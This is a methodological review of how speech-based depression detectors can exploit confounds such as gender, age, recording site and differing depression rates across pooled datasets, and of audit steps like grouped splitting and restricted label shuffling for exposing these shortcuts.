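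A detector can score as almost perfectly fair by flagging almost everyone. In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) trained a text model on DAIC-WOZ with a penalty for performing differently across racial and ethnic groups. The model found at least 98% of the depressed people in all three groups, but its balanced accuracy of about 57% implies that it also flagged roughly 85% of those who were not depressed.

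Without the penalty, the model found none of the three depressed Hispanic participants, so finding even one would have raised the share from zero to a third. The labels may also be wrong. Junias and colleagues count 23 depressed women and 19 depressed men, whereas the full dataset has 31 and 26. Their counts almost match those of the training and validation sets alone (24 and 19), which suggests that they treated everyone in the test set as not depressed.

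### Comparing American and Chinese datasets

The effect of gender on a detector may also depend on where and how researchers collect the data. In *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction*, Cameron, Cheong and colleagues (2024) compared E-DAIC with CMDC, a Chinese dataset of 78 people who answered 12 clinically approved questions. They trained seven simple classifiers on each dataset, using speech, text, video and combinations of these. The type of classifier that did best overall was 93% accurate from speech in CMDC and 69% in E-DAIC, where it did no better than always answering "not depressed".

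In CMDC, the relationship between depression and some acoustic features differed between women and men, while E-DAIC showed no clear difference. Cameron and colleagues also report the ratio of positive predictions for women to those for men. With speech features, this ratio was between 0.44 and 0.75 in CMDC and between 0.81 and 1.00 in E-DAIC, so the E-DAIC results look fairer.

This comparison may be misleading because "positive" seems to mean different things in the two datasets. For E-DAIC, an accuracy of 69% means about 85 errors among 275 people. Even if the classifier identified all 86 depressed people, its F1 for the depressed class could be no higher than 172/(172 + 85) = 0.67. The reported F1 is 0.80, so it must be for the people who are not depressed. If the ratio uses the same definition, it compares how often women and men were labeled as not depressed, whereas the CMDC scores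 are consistent with a ratio comparing how often they were labeled as depressed.

Cameron and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether the differences between the datasets come from culture or from how the teams collected the data. Recording people in both countries with one protocol would help separate these explanations.

### Age, ethnicity and language

Age can be a much stronger shortcut than gender when researchers compare older patients with younger volunteers. In *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026) compared 106 Parkinson's patients (average age 72) with 147 controls (average age 45). A predictor that used only age reached an AUC of 0.875, while a large neural network that analysed their voice recordings reached 0.843.

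Among participants aged 60 to 80, the AUC from age alone fell to 0.568, but the network's was still 0.787, so the network had learned something besides age, though not necessarily signs of disease. All 62 Canadian participants were patients, so it could also have used differences between recording sites. Restricting the test to Americans in the same age range lowered the network's AUC to 0.726, which Shukla and colleagues consider their least confounded estimate.

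The evidence on age in depression detection is more reassuring, but there is less of it. *Cross-Cultural Identification of Acoustic Voice Features for Depression* (2025) reports that adjusting the features for age and sex in Vietnamese and Japanese recordings changed the AUC by no more than 0.003. Testing within narrow age groups would be a useful check. Education is harder to assess separately because, for example, the demographic model tested in Oldenburg combined it with age and sex.

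*Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial system on 2,007 real calls between health plan members and their case managers. Within groups defined by age, sex and social vulnerability, agreement between predicted and actual PHQ-8 scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect. Gender cannot explain the agreement within a single-sex group. However, the text model also received the case managers' words and may have used them as a shortcut. Some of the researchers worked for the system's developer.

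Ethnicity and accent can affect the same vocal features that researchers use to detect depression. In a dataset of 30 native English speakers, Yang and colleagues found higher jitter and shimmer among African American and Hispanic men than among White men. If depression rates differed between these groups in a training set, a detector could use ethnicity as a shortcut, much as classifiers of abusive text can use dialect. The dataset included only six African American and nine Hispanic speakers, so the differences may partly reflect individual voices. Yang and colleagues also treated 229 recordings of these people as separate observations, so their tests overstate the statistical significance of the differences.

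The same dataset also provides an example of the opposite problem, a model missing a difference between groups. African American participants reported less anxiety about public speaking than White participants, and Hispanic participants reported more, but a simple model based on four vocal features predicted nearly the same average anxiety for every group. Yang and colleagues excluded non-native speakers because accent could distort the acoustic measurements, so they did not test the model on this group.

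## Pooled datasets with different rates of depression

Gender predicts depression only weakly, but when researchers combine several datasets, the dataset a recording came from can predict depression much better. Researchers are tempted to combine datasets because each one is small. The median number of participants was 118 in the evaluations included in *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, a 2026 review.

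Suppose a team pools ANDROIDS, an Italian dataset in which about half of the speakers are depressed, with EATD, a Mandarin dataset in which about a fifth are. A classifier that could only tell the two languages apart could rank people by depression better than chance by giving every Italian speaker a higher score than every Mandarin speaker. Keeping each speaker's recordings entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set does not prevent this, because both sets still contain people from ANDROIDS and EATD.

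### The AUC from the dataset alone

In October 2026, Polak and colleagues calculated how well this shortcut could perform, using only the size of each dataset and its share of depressed speakers. They consider a predictor whose only input is which dataset a person belongs to. It gives everyone in dataset *k* the same score, *p*ₖ, the share of people in that dataset who are depressed. They call its AUC the corpus-only AUC (a corpus is a collection of recordings).

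In each pair of a depressed and a non-depressed person, the predictor is right if the depressed person comes from the dataset with the higher rate of depression, and wrong if they come from the one with the lower rate. People from the same dataset tie, as do people from datasets with equal rates. If dataset *k* has *P*ₖ depressed and *N*ₖ non-depressed people, and *P* and *N* are the totals, then

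AUC = [ Σ *P*ⱼ*N*ₖ (over *p*ⱼ > *p*ₖ) + ½ Σ *P*ⱼ*N*ₖ (over *p*ⱼ = *p*ₖ) ] / (*PN*)

where the second sum includes the pairs within each dataset (*j* = *k*). With only two groups, this gives the same result as the gender-only AUC in the previous section. If every dataset has the same rate, all pairs tie and the AUC is 0.5.

Polak and colleagues applied the formula to 590 speakers from five datasets. Two of the datasets, MPDD-Elderly and MPDD-Young, are Mandarin collections from a 2025 competition. The pair counts below are calculated from the numbers of speakers they report.

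| Dataset | Depressed | Not depressed | Rate | Pairs ranked correctly | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS (reading) | 58 | 54 | 52% | 58 × 386 = 22,388 | 3,132 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 41 | 100 | 29% | 41 × 286 = 11,726 | 4,100 |
| EATD | 30 | 132 | 19% | 30 × 154 = 4,620 | 3,960 |
| MPDD-Elderly | 11 | 76 | 13% | 11 × 78 = 858 | 836 |
| MPDD-Young | 10 | 78 | 11% | 0 | 780 |
| Total | 150 | 440 | 25% | 39,592 | 12,808 |

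In the first row, 386 is the number of non-depressed people in the four datasets with lower rates, and the rows below work the same way. There are 150 × 440 = 66,000 pairs. The predictor gets 39,592 points for correctly ranked pairs and 6,404 for ties, so its AUC is 45,996/66,000, or 0.697, even though it uses no speech.

The rates depend partly on how researchers define depression. The original MPDD labels counted people with mild symptoms as depressed, and Polak and colleagues raised the threshold to make the datasets more comparable. A different threshold would have given a different corpus-only AUC for the same speakers.

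The table also shows that only 19% of the pairs in the pooled AUC compare people from the same dataset, recorded under the same conditions. A classifier that always ranked people by dataset first, and then detected depression perfectly within each dataset, would score only 52,400/66,000, or 0.79. One that detected depression perfectly and ignored the datasets would score 1. The corpus-only AUC is therefore not an upper limit, and Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting it from a model's AUC. It measures what a classifier could score from dataset identity alone, and a classifier may use all, some or none of that information.

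### Pooled and held-out results

A classifier can use the different rates of depression only if its features reveal which dataset a recording came from. Polak and colleagues gave all the audio the same sampling rate and average loudness, then trained a simple classifier to identify each speaker's dataset from the eGeMAPS measurements or from the features of one of five self-supervised networks. It was still 97.5 to 99.8% accurate, compared with 27.5% for always choosing the largest dataset.

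Differences in language make this task easier, but three of the five datasets are in Mandarin. The classifier made at most about 15 errors among 590 people, so it must have separated most of the Mandarin speakers by dataset too. Differences in speaking task, age, microphone and room could all have helped.

They then trained depression classifiers on the same features and tested them in two ways. In the pooled test, they divided all 590 speakers into five groups and tested on each group in turn. In the leave-one-corpus-out test, they trained the classifiers on four datasets and tested them on the fifth.

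| Features | Held-out AUC | Pooled AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 0.434 | 0.725 | 0.291 |
| mHuBERT-147 | 0.461 | 0.681 | 0.220 |
| WavLM-Base+ | 0.472 | 0.680 | 0.209 |
| WavLM-Base | 0.467 | 0.675 | 0.208 |
| HuBERT | 0.456 | 0.665 | 0.208 |
| eGeMAPS | 0.475 | 0.629 | 0.154 |

The pooled results suggest that all six feature sets contain some information about depression, but the held-out results suggest that none of it carries over to a new dataset. Choosing features by pooled AUC would have favoured XLS-R, which has the lowest held-out AUC.

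The six held-out AUCs are all below 0.5, which is weak evidence that the classifiers learned cues that reverse in new data. Polak and colleagues do not state how they combined the five datasets. If each AUC is a simple average across the datasets, chance alone would usually produce values between about 0.43 and 0.57. This range is wide mainly because the MPDD datasets have so few depressed speakers. The six results also come from the same people, so they are not independent.

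The difference between the two AUCs does not measure the effect of the shortcut either. Polak and colleagues note that they weighted the training data differently in the two tests. For the pooled test, they balanced depressed and non-depressed speakers across the whole collection. For the held-out test, they gave each training dataset the same total weight and balanced the two classes within it. The ten depressed speakers in MPDD-Young therefore count for as much as the 58 ANDROIDS patients, so a few unusual voices can strongly influence the classifier. This weighting could lower the held-out AUC even if the pooled classifier had not used the shortcut.

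### Shuffled labels and equalised rates

Shuffling the labels within each dataset is a more direct test. It keeps each dataset's rate of depression but breaks any link between a person's voice and their own label. If the pooled AUC still exceeds the held-out AUC, signs of depression cannot be the reason. Polak and colleagues repeated the shuffling 200 times for three nested collections and averaged the results over four self-supervised networks.

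| Datasets | Speakers | Corpus-only AUC | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mandarin datasets | 337 | 0.567 | 0.003 |
| With DAIC-WOZ added | 478 | 0.621 | 0.023 |
| With ANDROIDS added | 590 | 0.697 | 0.060 |

The difference that remains after shuffling grows with the corpus-only AUC, as it should if the classifiers use the corpora's different rates of depression. But three overlapping collections can only show an ordering, and each step also adds a new language. The remaining difference is also modest, between a fifth and a third of the 0.21 to 0.29 that the self-supervised networks had with the real labels.

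In another experiment, Polak and colleagues left the labels unchanged but discarded speakers until about 19% of those remaining in each dataset were depressed. This lowered the corpus-only AUC to 0.501. They ran this analysis separately, so its starting values differ slightly from those above.

| Condition | Speakers | Difference, eGeMAPS | Difference, WavLM-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 590 | 0.113 | 0.206 |
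| Smaller sample, original rates | 455 | 0.102 | 0.209 |
| Equalised rates | 454 | −0.032 | 0.023 |
| Importance weights | 590 | 0.052 | 0.194 |
| Importance weights, datasets weighted equally | 590 | 0.058 | 0.193 |

Equalising the datasets' rates of depression almost eliminated the difference between the pooled and held-out AUCs. Shrinking the sample by the same amount without changing the rates had hardly any effect, so the loss of data alone does not explain the result. However, the 95% interval for WavLM-Base's remaining difference runs from −0.067 to 0.115, so more than half of the original difference could remain.

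The smaller sample is also an imperfect control, because it matches the total number of speakers but not the number who are depressed. At the original rates, 455 speakers include about 116 depressed people, while the equalised sample has about 86. Most of the depressed people removed to equalise the rates must have come from ANDROIDS, where only about 13 of the 58 patients could be kept with all 54 controls. These patients had a clinical diagnosis and were in treatment, so they may have been easier to identify than people who had only scored above a questionnaire threshold. Removing them could have lowered the pooled AUC for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

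This might partly explain why equalising the rates lowered the WavLM-Base difference by 0.183, although only 0.060 remained after shuffling. Shuffling may also have underestimated the shortcut, because a classifier that fits hundreds of features to random labels learns a lot of noise. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that classifiers use the difference in rates, but how much it contributes is uncertain.

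Importance weights can equalise the rates during training without discarding anyone's data. For a target rate *p*\*, each depressed person in dataset *k*, which has rate *p*ₖ, gets the weight *p*\*/*p*ₖ, and everyone else gets (1 − *p*\*)/(1 − *p*ₖ). With a target of 19%, a depressed ANDROIDS speaker would get a weight of 0.37 and a non-depressed one a weight of 1.68.

The weights halved the difference for eGeMAPS but had little effect for WavLM-Base. One possible reason is that WavLM-Base gives the classifier 768 numbers per speaker, more than the number of speakers, so it can fit nearly every training label whatever the weights are. It is less able to do this with the 88 eGeMAPS measurements. The weights also do not change the test data, so scoring ANDROIDS speakers higher still improves the classifier's test results.

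### The same shortcut in chest X-rays

Medical imaging researchers had already shown this problem on a far larger scale. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) pooled chest X-rays from two American hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861.

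A neural network trained on data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Networks trained on each hospital alone scored 0.802 and 0.750, respectively, so pooling made the overall result look much better without clearly improving detection at either hospital. Polak and colleagues do not report AUCs within each depression dataset, which would be the most direct check on their pooled classifiers.

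Training on pooled data may still have been useful, even though the pooled test score was misleading. On X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, the pooled network had an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for the networks trained on data from a single hospital. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the improvement is uncertain.

Zech and colleagues also deliberately varied the rates of pneumonia. They drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899, but the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The two Indiana estimates are imprecise and their confidence intervals overlap, but the fall suggests that differences in rates can make a classifier less accurate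 at other hospitals as well as inflate its score on pooled data.

### Failure when the rates are equal

Equal rates of depression across pooled datasets do not guarantee that a detector will work on a new dataset. About ten years ago, Alghowinem, Goecke and colleagues, in *Cross-Cultural Depression Recognition from Vocal Biomarkers*, combined recordings of 130 people from Australia, the United States and Germany. Each dataset had as many severely depressed people as people with little or no depression, so a classifier that knew only which dataset a recording came from would have an AUC of exactly 0.5.

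They first tested on one person at a time, training on everyone else in the combined data. Balanced accuracy was between 74.6 and 84.8%, depending on which datasets they combined. When they tested on datasets left out of training, balanced accuracy fell to between 39.8 and 58.3%, or roughly chance.

The pooled test gives little indication of how the classifier would do in a fourth country, although Alghowinem and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that their approach works across languages and cultures. The training data still included other people from the test speaker's dataset, and a flexible classifier can learn a separate rule for each dataset, such as one based on how patients sound in a particular clinic's interviews. That rule will work for the next person from that clinic whether it reflects depression or the recording conditions.

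Leave-one-corpus-out evaluation blocks the shortcut based on rates. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, used this method on four datasets of people with and without cognitive impairment. A predictor given only the dataset's identity had an AUC of exactly 0.5, because it gave everyone in the held-out dataset the same score. A classifier based on transcripts had an average AUC of 0.769, but this ranged from 0.968 on one dataset to 0.520, close to chance, on another.

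Lu and colleagues attribute such failures partly to features that reverse direction between datasets. Of 70 measures of speech and language, 59 were higher in impaired people in at least one of the four datasets and lower in at least one other. However, a measure unrelated to impairment would have the same direction in all four only one time in eight, so about 61 would reverse by chance if all 70 were unrelated. The count alone therefore cannot distinguish real reversals from noise, although a few measures, such as the share of pronouns, were consistently higher in impaired people.

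### Differences between patients

A detector can also fail on new data because the people or the labels are different. In the study by Menne and colleagues, a classifier trained only on data from Aachen had an AUC of 0.93 there and 0.63 in Oldenburg. A difference in rates of depression cannot explain the drop, because the classifier was trained at only one site and the rates were similar, at 46% in Aachen and 51% in Oldenburg. After adjustment for age and education, the speech classifier's AUC in Oldenburg was 0.59, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.74.

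Recording conditions and demographics may explain part of the drop, but the Oldenburg patients also had milder symptoms. Their average score on the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II), a self-report questionnaire, was 16.5, compared with 26.4 in Aachen. In Aachen, a classifier that used only this questionnaire had performed about as well as the speech classifier. In Oldenburg, the questionnaire classifier had an AUC of 0.82 and found only 55% of the patients. Diagnosed patients who report few current symptoms may also show fewer signs of depression in their voices, so even a speech detector that used no shortcuts might have done worse in Oldenburg.

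Another illness can change how people speak. Multiple sclerosis (MS), for example, can slow speech and make the voice harsher, which could resemble depression. In *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis*, Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on DAIC-WOZ and applied them to 50 Swiss German speakers with MS. They report a balanced accuracy of 66%, rising to 74% with a detector that used only an estimate of how positive the speech sounded.

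These figures do not show how well the detectors worked for people with MS. Only four of the 50 were depressed, so the share a detector found would have to be a multiple of 25%, not the reported 41%. That figure fits 7 of 17, the number of depressed people in a test set that combined the MS group with 44 people from DAIC-WOZ. A detector tested on this combined set could again use the dataset as a shortcut. Labelling everyone from DAIC-WOZ as depressed and everyone with MS as not depressed would correctly identify 13 of the 17 depressed people and 46 of the 77 others, and the average of those two rates is 68%.

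The detectors could not have learned this rule, because Gonzalez-Machorro and colleagues trained them only on DAIC-WOZ and scaled the features separately for each dataset. But a detector's result would still improve if it gave the MS recordings lower scores for any reason. Going by the published percentages, the 74% detector found all 13 depressed people when tested on DAIC-WOZ alone, and 13 of 17 in the combined test. If it was the same detector both times, it found none of the four depressed people with MS. This inference is uncertain, because the same subtraction gives an impossible result for another set of features.

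### Differences in language, task and label

When a depression detector fails on speech in another language, it is hard to isolate the effect of the language. In *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, two simple classifiers trained on English interviews from E-DAIC labelled all ten Mandarin test speakers from MODMA as not depressed, although five were. Similar classifiers trained on Mandarin speech did little better than chance on the same ten people, with AUCs of about 0.54, but did much better when tested on all 52 MODMA speakers, one at a time. The choice of ten test speakers may therefore have contributed to the failure as much as the change of language.

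A detector that gives everyone the same label may also have the wrong threshold rather than the wrong features. If it scores Mandarin recordings lower overall, it could still rank the depressed speakers above the others. It would then need a new threshold, and choosing one requires some labelled recordings from the new setting. AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it can distinguish a poorly chosen threshold from uninformative features.

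Tone is one reason a detector might not transfer to Mandarin. Tao and colleagues suggest that pitch is a less useful sign of depression in tonal languages, where changes in pitch distinguish words, though the large hospital study of Chinese women described earlier did find differences in pitch. Slower speech may apply across more languages as a sign of depression. Tao and colleagues cite research that linked it to more severe depression in English, Spanish and Dutch.

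The datasets differ in speaking task as well as language. In the pooled experiments, ANDROIDS speakers read a fable, DAIC-WOZ participants answered Ellie's questions, and the people with MS described the weather and a memory prompted by the word "grass". *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) attributes the poor transfer of models trained on MODMA to differences in task and a lack of training data. It reports better results for models trained on English datasets, mostly with weighted F1 scores above 70 to 80%. But weighted F1 can make a model look better than it is, since always answering "not depressed" would score 73% on a dataset like EATD.

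Pooled datasets often define depression differently too. In the collection that Polak and colleagues used, people counted as depressed if they had a psychiatrist's diagnosis or scored above a threshold on one of several questionnaires. A detector that predicted questionnaire scores well could miss diagnosed patients whose treatment was working, and these errors would look like a failure to generalise.

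A classifier can sometimes transfer between datasets that label depression differently. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* describes a classifier trained on facial movements in a German trial, with labels from clinical interviews. It reached an AUC of 0.70 on E-DAIC, where the labels come from the PHQ-8. However, only one of several training configurations gave this result, predictions of depression severity failed almost completely, and the study concerns faces rather than voices. For detectors that combine speech and text, *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a systematic review, found that accuracy clearly deteriorated on external data.

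These explanations cannot be separated using the five datasets that Polak and colleagues pooled, because only one is in English and only one is in Italian. A better comparison would use several datasets in each language, with the same speaking task and the same questionnaire. Researchers should also train and test a classifier within each new dataset. If that classifier cannot detect depression, a detector trained on other datasets could fail there for the same reason, whether or not it relied on a shortcut.

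## Splitting by group and testing for shortcuts

A low score on a new dataset shows that a detector failed there, but not why. Researchers can narrow down the reasons by auditing the detector on the data they already have. The order of the audit steps matters because a mistake in an early step distorts the later ones.

1. List every variable that links recordings, such as speaker, session, interviewer, site, device and dataset.
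2. Divide the data so that linked recordings stay together.
3. Fit all preprocessing on the training data only.
4. Score predictors that use only the majority class or only the confounds.
5. Train and test on input without the intended signal.
6. Shuffle the labels within groups and retrain.
7. Measure how well the features identify the speaker, site or dataset.
8. Hold out a whole site or dataset.
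9. Compute the uncertainty by resampling speakers.

### Building the folds

In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into parts, called folds, and test on each in turn after training on the rest. All recordings of one person must stay in the same fold, so researchers need to know which recordings share a speaker. A team that pooled DAIC-WOZ with E-DAIC under separate participant numbers would have the same people in the training and test data. Official splits can have this problem too. *SpeechDx* (2026), a benchmark for clinical speech, replaced the published split of a COVID-19 dataset because its parts shared speakers.

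Speakers can also be linked indirectly. If A talks with B in one recording and B talks with C in another, all three belong in the same fold. An interviewer who met everyone would link the whole dataset, making it impossible to split. The practical solution is to keep each speaker's recordings together in every split and test the other variables separately, by holding out one site or interviewer at a time.

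A common algorithm, used by GroupKFold in the software library scikit-learn, sorts the speakers by their number of recordings and, starting with the speaker who has the most, puts each one into the fold that is currently smallest. Researchers often shuffle the rows and run the algorithm again to get a new division, but Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) point out in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* that the order of the rows hardly affects the division. Ten shuffles of a Parkinson's voice dataset all produced the same division, so the results would have looked far more stable than they were.

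A related tool, StratifiedGroupKFold, can shuffle the groups and, where possible, keeps the share of patients similar in each fold. It produced ten different divisions of the 32 speakers. The average AUC across folds was 0.723, compared with 0.780 from the single fixed division.

### Keeping test data out of preprocessing

Choosing features before splitting the data can inflate a score even when no person appears in both the training and test sets. Datta and Miranda Soberanis showed this with blood samples from 59 people, each with 22,277 measurements of gene activity. They used everyone's labels to pick the 50 measurements that best separated Parkinson's patients from controls, then cross-validated a classifier on those 50. The AUC was 0.998, but it fell to 0.711 when they repeated the selection inside each training fold. Speech researchers face the same risk if they pick the most promising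 of 1,024 HuBERT features for a hundred participants before splitting the data.

Choosing the measurements by variance, without using labels, did not inflate the AUC (0.502 against 0.518). But the classifier had reduced every coefficient to zero and had no predictive performance to inflate, so this is weak evidence that label-free selection is safe.

Preprocessing can also affect results in other ways, even when it doesn't use the labels. Baah-Mensah and Owusu cite an emotion recogniser whose published accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.3% when its developers normalised the features separately for each speaker, including the test speakers. That step is legitimate only if the finished system will have several recordings of each new person. Baah-Mensah and Owusu also warn against making altered copies of recordings before dividing the data, because a pitch-shifted copy of a test recording can then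 end up in the training data. The safest rule is to fit everything, including the threshold between yes and no, within each fold's training and validation data, as *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* (2026) does.

### The dispute over splitting by recording or by person

Some researchers dispute that data should always be split by person. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known argument for doing so. Saeb and colleagues imagine two healthy people who walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second and two Parkinson's patients who walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed does not separate the groups, so a classifier tested on a new person does no better than chance. But if each person has ten recordings and these are split without regard to whose they are, the classifier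 learns that anyone walking at 0.4 is healthy and classifies every recording correctly.

Saeb and colleagues also simulated patients and controls, so they could generate new people and measure the true error on them. Splitting by person estimated this error closely, while splitting by recording greatly underestimated it. Of the 62 papers they reviewed that used phones or wearable sensors, 28 had split by recording. The median error was 5.6% in those papers and 13.0% in the others, although the two groups of papers also studied different problems.

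Max Little, a reviewer of Saeb et al., objected to splitting by person in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). He describes a model in which each person's recordings cluster around that person's values but are otherwise independent. Under this model, splitting the recordings at random gives training and test sets with the same distribution, as cross-validation theory requires. Removing a whole person leaves a gap in the training data, so the classifier may miss a pattern it needs and score too low. Little adds that splitting by person does not remove other confounds, such as patients being older than controls, and may give false reassurance.

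The first argument describes new recordings of the same people, but a clinic would also see new patients. Each new patient adds a cluster that was absent from the training data, so the clinic would face the same mismatch Little objects to. Saeb and colleagues reply that splitting by recording would let researchers diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. The underfitting point is still useful, because a low score on new speakers may reflect too few training speakers rather than a lack of signal. Little is also right about other confounds, as the silence and interviewer experiments show.

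He suggests trying both splits and treating a large gap as a warning. But a small gap alone is not reassuring. Baah-Mensah and Owusu found relatively small gaps for one emotion recogniser, mainly because it had learned little under either condition.

Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, explains that a detector meant for strangers must be tested on people who aren't in its training data, while one meant to follow a known patient can train on that patient's past recordings. The test must then use later recordings, because a random split would let the detector use the patient's future to predict their present. A fair test would also use only labels the clinic would have had at the time, and compare the detector with a rule that repeats the last known diagnosis.

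### Baselines and partial inputs

Once the folds are sound, the easiest check is to train a small model on only the known confounds, such as age, gender, site and recording length, using the same folds as the detector. A high score shows that these variables predict the label in this dataset, but not that the detector uses them. Even if the score is low, there may be confounds that nobody recorded. As with the corpus-only AUC, it is a mistake to subtract this baseline from the detector's score.

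When the task is to predict severity, the simplest baseline is to predict the average score for everyone. Danylenko and Unold's audio model did no better than this baseline on new people, where its *R*² was slightly negative. Yet its PHQ-8 predictions were off by 5.0 points on average, which is within the range of 3.66 to 5.42 for the best-documented published models on the test set.

If a classifier trained only on silence or on the interviewer's lines predicts the label better than chance, that input carries information about the label. This partial-input test does not show that a detector trained on whole recordings uses that information, because the classifier in the test had nothing else to learn from. Breaths left in the "silence" can raise the score, as may have happened in the Parkinson's recordings. A classifier too weak to learn anything can also miss a confound, so researchers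 should run the same classifier on the full input too.

### Shuffling labels within groups

A standard permutation test repeatedly shuffles everyone's labels, retrains the classifier and records its score, to show what scores chance alone can produce. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to the confounds as well as to the disease, so a classifier that relies entirely on a confound such as age would still pass.

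Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, restrict the shuffling so that it breaks only one of these links, as in the within-dataset shuffling described earlier:

1. Put people into groups by the confound, for example younger women, older women, younger men and older men.
2. Divide the data into training and test sets.
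3. Shuffle the labels within each group, separately in the training and test sets.
4. Train on the shuffled training labels and score the classifier against the shuffled test labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.

The classifier can still learn that older men are more often ill, but not which older men are ill. An average AUC above 0.5 therefore comes from the confound. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, proves a simple version of this for a single feature *X* and label *Y*. If *Y*\* is the shuffled label and *C* the confound, then

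partial covariance of *X* and *Y* given *C* = Cov(*X*, *Y*) − average of Cov(*X*, *Y*\*)

The last term is the part of the association that the confound explains, and subtracting it leaves the association within the groups.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the method to smartphone recordings of people walking, using six groups defined by age and gender. Their Parkinson's classifiers had AUCs just above 0.81, but the shuffled labels still gave about 0.70. To estimate the AUC without the confound, they use

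corrected AUC = 0.5 + (observed AUC − *m*) × *s*₀ / *s*

where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the AUCs from restricted shuffling, and *s*₀ is the standard deviation from ordinary shuffling. The result was about 0.66. Simply adding the difference of 0.11 to 0.5 would give 0.61, but restricted shuffling produces less varied scores, so the formula stretches the difference by a factor of about 1.5.

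If the observed score is higher than nearly all the scores from shuffled labels, the classifier has learned something beyond the listed confound. That could be the disease or an unlisted confound, such as the microphone. A high average score after shuffling doesn't quite prove that the original classifier used the confound. Shuffling the labels removes the competing signal, so the original classifier might have relied on the confound less than the retrained ones did.

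The test can also underestimate a confounder's effect if the groups are too broad. When Chaibub Neto and colleagues divided age into only two bands, the test missed much of age's effect. The estimate rose as they added bands, up to four. Narrow bands are impractical in small datasets, though. Six groups would leave about eight people each in the DAIC-WOZ test set, and shuffling labels within a group has no effect if everyone in it has the same label.

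For the same reason, shuffling within speakers is useless when each speaker has only one label. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) instead swaps labels between people, giving all of a person's recordings the same new label. A random split then puts some of those recordings in training and some in testing. The new labels are unrelated to the disease, but a classifier can still recognise the person and repeat their label.

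With voice recordings from 22 people, the shuffled labels produced an average AUC of 0.95. The score with the real labels fell in the middle of the shuffled scores, so it was no evidence that the classifier had detected Parkinson's disease. Underfitting cannot explain this result, which weakens Little's alternative account. The shuffled scores fell when there were more speakers, as we would expect if voices were becoming harder to memorise. The test is useful for checking published results where the same speakers appear in both the training and test data. If the data are split by person, the classifier cannot use arbitrary labels it learned in training to label the test speakers, so the average AUC should be close to 0.5.

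### Information that is present and information that is used

An identity probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the speaker, site or dataset from a detector's features. If it succeeds, the features contain that information, but *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* shows why this doesn't prove that the detector uses it. A classifier trained only to recognise people from their brain signals reached an AUC of 1.000 for depression when the researchers looked up each recognised person's diagnosis. But a classifier trained on diagnoses and tested on new people reached 0.959, so the same features also contained information that did not depend on recognising anyone. That information could be a sign of depression or another difference between the groups.

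Partly removing speaker information also leaves it unclear whether a detector relies on identity. Yeh and colleagues trained a version of their fine-tuned wav2vec model to discard speaker information. Speaker identification fell from 90.95% to 67.25%, while depression accuracy with speaker overlap fell only from 97.65% to 94.78%. The model could still have been using identity, because 67% is about 25 times the level of chance, and a detector can give the right label without naming the speaker if it places the voice on the correct side of the boundary.

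If nearly all patients come from one clinic, a probe for recording site can also identify the clinic by detecting the illness. Datta and Miranda Soberanis avoided this problem in their blood data by looking only at Parkinson's patients, who had joined the study in two groups. Gene activity still predicted a patient's group with an AUC of 0.906, so the groups differed in something other than diagnosis. In a subset with equal numbers of patients and controls from the same recruitment group, the disease classifier still had an AUC of 0.838, so it did not depend entirely on this confound.

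To show that a classifier uses a cue, researchers have to change the cue and see whether the classifier's predictions or performance change. The size-matched experiment on speaker overlap did this by changing who was in the training data, and Polak and colleagues did it by equalising the rates of depression across datasets. Researchers can also change the input to a trained detector, for instance by replacing the pauses in a healthy person's recording with a patient's. If the depression score rises, the detector uses the pauses.

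*A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) compared parts of the same person's E-DAIC interview, which a language model had sorted by how much they dealt with symptoms of depression. The text detector's average predicted probability of depression was 0.42 higher on the symptom-heavy parts, while the audio detector's barely changed (−0.004). Since both parts came from the same person, differences between speakers cannot explain the shift. The text detector evidently responds to talk of symptoms, which may be fair evidence in an interview but is not a subtle sign in how someone speaks. The audio result is harder to interpret, because a detector that ignored its input would also show no change.

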